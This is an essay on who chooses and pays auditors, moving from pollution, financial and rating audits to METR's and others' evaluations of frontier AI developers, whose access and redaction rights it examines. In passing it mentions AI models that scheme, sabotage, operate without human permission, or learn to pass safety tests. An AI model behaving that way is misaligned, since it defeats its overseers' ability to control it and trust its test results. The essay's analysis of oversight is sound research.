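Under rotation and limits on consulting, the company being audited still chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Very few governments have stopped companies from doing either, so the evidence comes from unusual settings, including Indian factories, South Korean companies, American bond ratings and garages in New York State. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where economists and the state pollution regulator changed the rules for randomly chosen factories.

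### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that this system already had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed specified degrees and a new licence every two years, and each team could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, compared with nine in Italy and ten in the European Union. The board could withdraw the licence of any auditor who filed false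 reports.

Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly $800. At the lower prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

### The trial

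The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and the audits for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A lottery |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool raised for the study |
| Fee | About $480 on average | $900 in year one; $700, $800 or $1,050 in year two, depending on accuracy |
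| Backchecks | None until late in year two, and only for research | A random 20 percent of readings, in both years |

For the backchecks, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Auditors in the new system knew that this might happen but not where. In the second year their pay depended on a score for each pollutant:

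score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

If an auditor reported 140 where the backcheck found 240, and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −1. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors earned the top rate, the next quarter the middle rate and the rest the lowest, which kept average pay at $900.

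### Reports just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from readings of particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 73 percent of factories emitted between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, and that only 7 percent exceeded it. Backchecks found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors did. An auditor who was only hiding violations would have had no reason to make clean factories look dirtier, so many auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

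The regression estimates for all pollutants together imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False compliance (the gap) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Auditors in the new system still reported 39 percent of factories as just under the particulate limit, while backchecks found 14 percent in that range.

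The same audit firms reported differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and who might check their work. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second, and Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. Readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms. This difference within firms can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system because it paid better. Better equipment bought with the higher fees can't explain it either, because firms could have used that equipment at every factory.

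The strictest version of this test compares each reading with its backcheck and each firm with itself. It uses far fewer readings, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance even at the 10% level, the loosest threshold in common use (p = 0.12).

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution at factories in the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the fall came from water pollutants and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because more honest audits gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish it, and the regulator was much harsher on very high readings. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10 percent of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, compared with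 more than 70 percent for readings above ten times the limit.

This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because much of it comes from a few extremely high readings at ordinary factories. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had long records of violations.

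### Which part of the package worked

The Gujarat reform changed both of the expected losses that an auditor weighs in DeAngelo's model, the loss from upsetting the client and the loss from being caught. The lottery and the central pool removed most of the first, because a factory could no longer dismiss its auditor or withhold the fee. Backchecks made auditors more likely to be caught, and the higher fee may have given them more to lose if they were. The bonus rewarded accuracy directly.

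Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they argue that some wouldn't work on their own. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. With backchecks but no assignment, lenient auditors would still have an advantage in winning clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would still have a reason to skip them.

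Timing gives some clues about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, although auditors in the new system had been reporting higher readings from the start. Late in the second year, research backchecks were done at ordinary factories, where the client still chose and paid the auditor. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck then reported more accurately at ordinary factories. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but if it is right, frequent checking can improve honesty even when the client pays.

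The higher fee probably mattered least on its own. It was about $420 above the ordinary average, but doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more. Leaving aside the risk of being caught, a typical auditor who had been inventing readings would not have made more profit by switching to honest work.

### Whether the reform lasted

The pollution board approved the new system in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and it introduced random assignment of auditors and fixed fees only in January 2015. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the trial, the board still had not started on-site backchecks in 2019. Board officials read the audit reports instead. None of them gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff and money, or that existing auditors may have influenced it.

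Random assignment lasted longer. According to a notice in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020), the board would again assign auditors "through randomization" for the year starting in April 2020.

In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found serious weaknesses in the audit reports themselves. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers the audits of 26 large industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the total amount of pollution emitted, and five of those were wrong because they mixed up units. Some readings did not match the board's own inspections, and the board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures. The state government replied that the law limits concentrations rather than total emissions, which fairly answers part of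 the criticism.

These problems look more like carelessness than favours to a client, and random assignment doesn't prevent carelessness. But the CAG did not repeat the trial's measurements, so its review can't show whether false reports of compliance came back. Backchecks, the part the board left out, would have shown this.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat model but had changed nothing by 2019. The national government has since adopted part of the model. Rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits that an auditor may undertake "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company under audit), which seems to conflict with random assignment. Mongabay India's *external auditors to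 supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid. The rules create an agency to monitor auditors' performance but don't require backchecks.

### From chimneys to company accounts

The Gujarat trial shows that auditors can respond strongly to who hires, pays and checks them. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in financial auditing, because many of Gujarat's auditors had apparently been inventing their figures. The BF Borgers case shows that this can happen in the United States too, but most audits of large companies go wrong in other ways. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, working for the company instead of an investor raised professional auditors' approval of aggressive accounting by only eight percentage points, which leaves much less room for improvement than in Gujarat.

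Pollution is also easier to check than profit. A backcheck on a bank's estimate of its loan losses would often show only that two honest accountants disagreed. A bonus for matching the second accountant's figure could teach auditors to guess what that accountant would say. The trial also provides little evidence about unconscious bias, because inventing a reading is deliberate.

Assigned auditors may also know less about the client. A factory audit took about three days of visits, while a new auditor of a large company needs months to learn the business. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggested assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. They also wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, but South Korea had been an exception for two decades by then.

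### South Korea's designated auditors

Until 1984 South Korea's institute of accountants assigned an auditor to every client. These audits had a poor reputation because auditors had no incentive to do better, according to *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013). The government then let companies choose their own auditors, but audits still had a poor reputation, which some blamed on excessive competition. In 1991 the financial regulator began choosing auditors for selected companies, a practice known as auditor designation. The company still pays the fee, so designation mainly tests the effect of changing who chooses the auditor.

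The regulator picked companies whose managers seemed most likely to pressure an auditor, such as companies with very high debts, a bad result in an official review of their accounts, or a suspicious change of auditor. It ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then matched the lists from the top down. Designation usually lasted a year or two.

Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found significantly lower discretionary accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their own. They found the same difference when the comparison companies had voluntarily changed auditors, so having a new auditor does not by itself explain it.

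Bae and colleagues reproduced this result but showed that it depended on the comparison group. Suppose companies that the regulator designates at some point have accruals of 1 percent of assets every year, whoever audits them, and all other companies have 2 percent. Comparing the two groups would make designation appear to lower accruals by one percentage point, but comparing the first group's designated years with its other years would correctly show no effect.

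When they added the same companies' other years, using data from 1993 to 2008, the benefit disappeared. In designated years, companies had larger accruals, measured by size regardless of whether they raised or lowered profit, and auditors worked fewer hours. The auditors were no more likely to issue modified opinions. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), a later version of the paper, again found no improvement and questioned whether letting clients hire and fire auditors threatens independence at all.

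That conclusion goes too far. The regulator assigned auditors to companies when they were in trouble, so their accounts were probably worse in those years, which could have hidden a real benefit. Bae, Kallapur and Rho argue that choosing troubled companies should make a benefit easier to find, because their managers have more reason to pressure an auditor. This would be convincing if the companies were equally troubled in the comparison years, but many presumably were not.

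Designated auditors also had a reason to please managers if they hoped to keep the client after the designation ended. In the year after it ended, 47 percent of companies changed auditors, so about half kept the one the regulator had picked. Bae and colleagues found similar results for designations that lasted more than three years, after which the auditor had to leave, but an auditor could not have known at the start that a designation would last that long.

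Mayhew and Pike (2004) avoided these problems in a laboratory experiment by randomly assigning whether investors or managers hired the auditors. Auditors hired by investors compromised their independence less often than those hired by managers. Bae and colleagues note that such an experiment leaves out professional standards and much else that affects real auditors.

### Designation for every listed company

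A later Korean rule allows a somewhat fairer test. After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, a 2018 law introduced periodic designation, according to Asia Economy's *Exemption from 'Auditor Appointment' for Companies with Excellent Governance*. A company chooses its own auditor for six years, and the regulator then chooses one for the next three. The first audits under this rule covered 2020. Healthy companies have to take part too, so designated auditors no longer work mainly for companies in trouble. By 2021 the two kinds of designation together covered 50.5 percent of listed companies, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

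Studies of the rule have had mixed results. 김, in *감사인의 주기적 변경이 보고이익의 조정과 가치관련성에 미치는 영향*, used 2,104 company-years from 2020 to 2022 and found no overall effect on discretionary accruals or on how closely share prices followed profits. Only 212 of these had periodically designated auditors, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, studied earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profit between years to make results look steady. They linked periodic designation to better reporting.

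The most informative study, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* (2025), followed companies into and out of periods when the regulator chose their auditor. Audit quality rose during these periods, especially where auditors put in more effort, and fell after companies regained the choice. But designated auditors did better than freely chosen auditors who had served for equally long only when they put in extra effort, and the later fall was no worse than after other changes of auditor. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from changing auditors, as in Korea's earlier experience with compulsory firm rotation, or from longer working hours.

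Korean companies have mostly complained about cost. Average audit fees for listed companies rose by 82 percent between 2017 and 2020, according to Asia Economy's *"Designated Audit Power Abuse" vs "Compliant Accounting Firms"*. The same reforms set standard numbers of audit hours, so designation explains only part of the rise. Designation does make it harder for a company to negotiate fees, because the company can't switch to a rival auditor. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance.

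Companies also dispute what lower accruals mean. In Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, they argue that designated auditors may forbid any unusual accounting treatment, even a legitimate one. The objection is reasonable, because an auditor who doesn't need to please managers also loses little by being too rigid. Overly cautious accounts can mislead investors too, although investors might prefer them to overstated accounts like Daewoo Shipbuilding's.

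Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral* reports that in 2025 the regulator let three well-governed companies postpone designation for three years. The Korean newspaper article *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (이데일리, 2026) reports that the regulator will begin reviewing the whole system from scratch in 2027, and describes fears that very low bids will return when designation ends. *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토* (박, 2026) reports that the regulator plans to examine companies whose audit hours have fallen sharply. The regulator is worried about competition for clients and about companies demanding lower fees because auditors now use AI. If low bids return, they will fit DeAngelo's account of how auditors compete for clients they hope to keep.

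### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The main American agencies used to charge investors, but later began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both often rated the same bond, so comparing their ratings can test whether who pays affects the rating.

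*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Using the same bonds removes differences between borrowers, and using Moody's as a benchmark removes changes in the economy that affected both agencies. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to Moody's level after issuers began to pay.

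S&P's ratings rose in 1974 only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or that had lower credit quality. S&P had more to gain from rating the first kind generously, and issuers of the second kind had more need of a generous rating. S&P might have had other reasons to raise its ratings, such as better information from companies that were now its customers, but better information would not obviously produce that pattern. The study doesn't establish that the new ratings were too generous, because the old ones could have been too harsh. It also doesn't completely isolate the effect of payment, because an issuer that pays can also threaten to take its business elsewhere.

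More recent comparisons use Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared its ratings with those of an issuer-paid agency for the same companies. Duflo and colleagues report that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which a general difference in method would not explain. They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found a similar split inside a single agency. Its internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

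Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so something else may have caused the improvement, but the result suggests that a second agency's ratings can push the first to produce better ones, even while issuers still pay it. The second agency's ratings would then work somewhat like a backcheck paid for by investors.

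Investors who pay for ratings have their own interests. For example, a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds could welcome a generous rating on a high-return bond. Investors also tend to share paid research, which makes it hard for a rating agency to live on subscriptions. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 outlined another solution, in which someone other than the issuer would assign the agency. The SEC studied the idea for complex debt securities but did not set up such a system.

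### Competition between testing garages

New York State limited the price of vehicle emissions tests but let customers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

A single driver brings a garage very little revenue, so dependence on one large client can't explain this leniency. Garages that cannot compete much on price may compete by being lenient, since drivers want a pass more than an accurate test. Cars in areas with many garages might be cleaner in ways the data do not record, but that would not explain why garages there lost more of the customers they failed. The result is a reason not to fix audit fees while still letting the client choose the auditor, as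 Duflo and colleagues also argued.

### Letting an insurer hire the auditor

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed in the early 2000s that insurers hire auditors. Under this plan, called financial statement insurance, a company would buy cover for investors' losses from errors in its accounts. The insurer would assess the company, then choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the amount of cover and the premium, and investors could read a high premium as a sign of risky accounts.

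The insurer would have a reason to want a strict audit because it would pay for missed errors. Its expected cost is:

expected cost = audit fee + P(missed error) × insured loss

Suppose the insured loss is $100 million and an extra $200,000 of audit work would lower the chance of a missed error from 2 to 1 percent. The insurer would pay for the work because it would save $1 million in expected claims, but a manager who wanted to hide the error would not pay for it.

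The company would still choose its insurer, and insurers competing for premiums might promise a less intrusive audit. They would have to charge enough to cover the resulting claims, which should limit such offers, but an insurer that underestimated the risk could make the same mistake as a careless auditor. The largest frauds would also be hard to insure in full. Cover of $100 million would have repaid less than 1% of the tens of billions of dollars that Enron's shareholders lost.

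Under Ronen's plan, companies would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly, and no government would have to assign auditors. No stock exchange or country appears to have tried it.

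## Who pays for audits of AI developers and what they control

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Outsiders need these developers' cooperation to check most of their safety claims, because the evidence is in unreleased models and internal records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine this evidence and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do for company accounts.

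Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale. At the first level, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and depends heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current work at the first level and think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers and would gain from more demand for audits, but their low rating also covers their own employers' work.

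### Donations, fees and free computing

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do and reviews developers' claims about risk. It takes no money from AI companies. METR says its funding comes from foundation and individual donations, Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably manage without fees from developers.

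METR has also tightened its rules on donors. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, said an earlier policy allowed donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone employed by a frontier AI company. But some of its supporters, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so any pressure from them would probably favour more alarming findings.

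METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units by which developers charge for using their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Cash income doesn't include these gifts. Suppose an evaluator takes no cash from a developer, but each year uses $5 million worth of that developer's free tokens on top of the $20 million it spends. The developer then supplies a fifth of the resources the evaluator uses.

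Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or scheme against their users, generally asks whoever commissions an evaluation to pay a fair market price, because it believes a working evaluation industry needs proper pay (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Under the same norms, Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on evaluating that developer.

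These rules protect an evaluator's independence under its current contract, but DeAngelo's theory concerns future contracts, and an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still hope that a pleased developer will hire it again. Apollo's published rules also set no limit on the share of its income that may come from one developer.

Taxpayers fund the British government's AI Security Institute. It has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so developers have controlled its access even though they don't pay for its work. AVERI, the nonprofit institute where Brundage works, promotes auditing and develops ideas for how it should operate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

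Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company's evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR as evaluators. The free tokens METR receives raise some doubt about its operational independence. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture therefore has other business with Anthropic to protect, as Andersen had with Enron.

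### Too few developers to spread the risk

If evaluators do charge fees, they will quickly exceed the limits that regulators set for financial auditors. The European Union's special review starts above 15 percent of an audit firm's fees, and Britain's limit for listed clients is generally 10 percent. For an AI auditor whose frontier clients all pay the same:

share of income from one developer = f ÷ n

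Here f is the share of the auditor's income that comes from frontier developers, and n is the number of those developers it audits. An auditor that does nothing else has f = 1, so it needs seven equal clients to stay below 15 percent and ten to avoid exceeding 10 percent. Even if it audited five developers, each would supply 20 percent of its income. To meet the limits, it would have to earn much of its money elsewhere:

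| Frontier developers audited | Income needed from other work, 15% limit | Income needed from other work, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |

The first two rows are more realistic than the last. If five developers each hired one of three competing auditors, the average auditor would have fewer than two of them as clients. Unequal fees would make an auditor more dependent on its biggest client, which would supply more than the average share of its fees.

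A large consulting or accounting firm could easily meet either limit. But the partner who runs its AI audits might still owe most of their career to one developer, as David Duncan did to Enron, and the firm might also want to sell software or advice to that developer.

Exceeding these limits doesn't prove that an auditor is lenient, since American accountants were, if anything, stricter with important clients. But AI auditors currently face little legal risk, so they may behave more like auditors in China before 2001, who were found to be lenient with such clients.

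### How access can work like a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still lose access by upsetting one. METR's research depends partly on unreleased models, internal monitoring data and other evidence that the public can't see. In DeAngelo's comparison, the value of future access can replace the quasi-rent from future fees, so the evaluator weighs the chance of losing access against the damage to its reputation if it is caught being too lenient. Access probably also helps METR attract donors and staff, which makes it more valuable.

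Developers usually give evaluators access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. An evaluator with a week before a model's launch can run fewer tests than one with two months. A developer can also provide the model but withhold records of how its staff use it, even though some of the greatest risks may come from that internal use. Restrictions like these make an evaluator less likely to find problems, so an honest report can still be too favourable.

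In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies supplied their most capable internal models and other confidential information. They had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also describes how much control the companies kept.

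Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and the three that turn out to have serious problems leave. The report could then accurately describe seven reasonably careful companies without mentioning the other three.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and some decisions along the way. It needed a fairly strong reason to challenge a redaction, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful researcher might drop such a claim. METR's effort to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies seems more harmful, because customers and investors can't reward the safer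 developer if they don't know which one it is.

METR's confidentiality policy tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information outside a published assessment (METR, 2026). Developers would be unlikely to share secrets without such a rule, but it means that METR's silence about a company is not evidence that the company has behaved well.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

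Social ties matter because experiments on auditor bias suggest that people can favour those they work with without noticing. But the argument about authority is stronger, since even a reviewer with no friends at Anthropic would depend on the company for access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor the way Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

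### What companies can remove from a report

The terms METR has published show large differences between projects that all count as independent assessment:

| METR project in 2026 | The developer's rights | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company assessment, February to March | Leave silently; redact its confidential information; no approval of the final report | Only those METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
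| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part | There were none |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November project came after Anthropic had given METR much deeper access. Six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and had company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms made METR more likely to find problems and harder to silence, but also gave it more to lose if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

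The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR, published a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Common terms would make it harder for a developer to pick whichever evaluator asks for the least. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms for much the same reason, to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its conditions can still look for an evaluator that doesn't apply them.

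### Critical reviews from an invited evaluator

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence on whether an evaluator will criticise a company it depends on for access. Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR checks the argument. In the first review, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and judged the redactions justified on balance.

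Later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) criticised the strength of Anthropic's reasoning in parts of a report on sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research. Anthropic revised both reports, and METR reviewed the revisions.

METR published its original and updated reviews together and explained the differences between them. This lets outsiders see the original criticism, which normally stays private in a financial audit, and more easily judge both the evaluator and the company.

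The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, as a best guess. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

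Anthropic could have blocked this review but removed nothing from it. After the company commented on the draft, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, but kept every conclusion. The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders learned of this judgment but could not examine the full evidence themselves.

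The veto still limits what can be learned from this case, because the public might never have heard of a harsher review if Anthropic had blocked it. An evaluator that knows a developer can block its work may also soften its first draft, although the October review shows little sign of this. Earlier criticism had not ended the relationship, however. Anthropic gave METR deeper access in October, after the critical reviews of March and May.

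METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because confidential details could help its rivals move faster, which is plausible. But much of the removed evidence had several reasonable interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would have been especially useful.

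The review published alongside it, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

Part of the disagreement was about how much AI had sped up research. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than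 "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, and the company believed the estimate was probably too high, which gave some support to the lower-sounding wording. But a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3, and METR objected publicly. The case resembles debatable estimates in company accounts, where managers choose the more comfortable of two defensible descriptions and an auditor has to decide whether to object.

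These reviews are evidence that an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still criticize it. They are much weaker evidence about fees, because METR accepts none. Anthropic also volunteered for review, so they don't show how an evaluator would fare with a company more hostile to criticism. And in October and November METR agreed with Anthropic on the point that mattered most to the company, that its current models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's independence will face a harder test if it ever concludes that the risk is high and that Anthropic should delay a valuable model.

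### Audits that technology companies bought

The best evidence on developers that pay for their own audits comes from older audits of simpler algorithms. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, announced the results of an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue said the audit showed that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and disagreed with that description, because the audit had covered one narrow use of the software and had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked the company for.

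The same year, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, described an audit of pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University, paid by pymetrics, examined its source code to check whether the software properly applied the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline for spotting discrimination. Under this rule, if 50 percent of men pass a test, at least 40 percent of women should too. The software passed the audit, but the researchers did not test whether the games identified people who would be good at the job. Several pymetrics employees, including its chief executive, co-wrote the paper.

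Neither case shows that an auditor changed a finding to please the client. The audits covered fairly narrow questions, and HireVue then described its audit's result as if it settled a broader question. A developer of frontier models could do the same by commissioning an honest test of one danger and advertising the result as proof that its model is safe.

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates, and rates its compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must then publish the report, though it can remove confidential information.

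The Act borrows several rules from financial auditing. An auditor can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months and must agree not to do so for the next 12. It can't conduct these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and Article 37 doesn't limit how much of the auditor's income can come from one client.

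The first reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms, and several found that platforms had failed to meet some of their duties. So auditors paid by the technology companies they audit will put negative findings in writing, at least when the law requires both the audit and its publication. The reports can't show how many other failures the auditors missed or excused. The European Commission investigates the same platforms, so its decisions may eventually provide a rough check on the auditors' ratings.

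No published study appears to compare AI audits that developers paid for with similar audits that someone else funded. Comparing Apollo's reports with METR's would not show whether the source of payment affects findings, because the two organisations ask different questions and get different access. In a fair test, several evaluators would get the same model, time and task, and would differ only in who hired and paid them.

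### How AI audits differ from financial audits

The financial evidence comes from a market where audits are mandatory. A listed company that dismisses a strict auditor must hire another, and investors can see the change. A frontier AI developer that is unhappy with its evaluator can often go without one. Anthropic and other companies have promised to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal duty. A developer's threat to drop its evaluator is therefore more credible than a listed company's threat to drop its auditor.

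Accountants also have detailed rules on what counts as a sale or a debt. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out that developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. A good result on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

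Vague standards make it easier to soften a finding, deliberately or not. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, professional auditors favoured the company that hired them where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Many questions about frontier AI also lack clear standards, so an evaluator who wants to believe a developer will usually find a defensible reason to do so.

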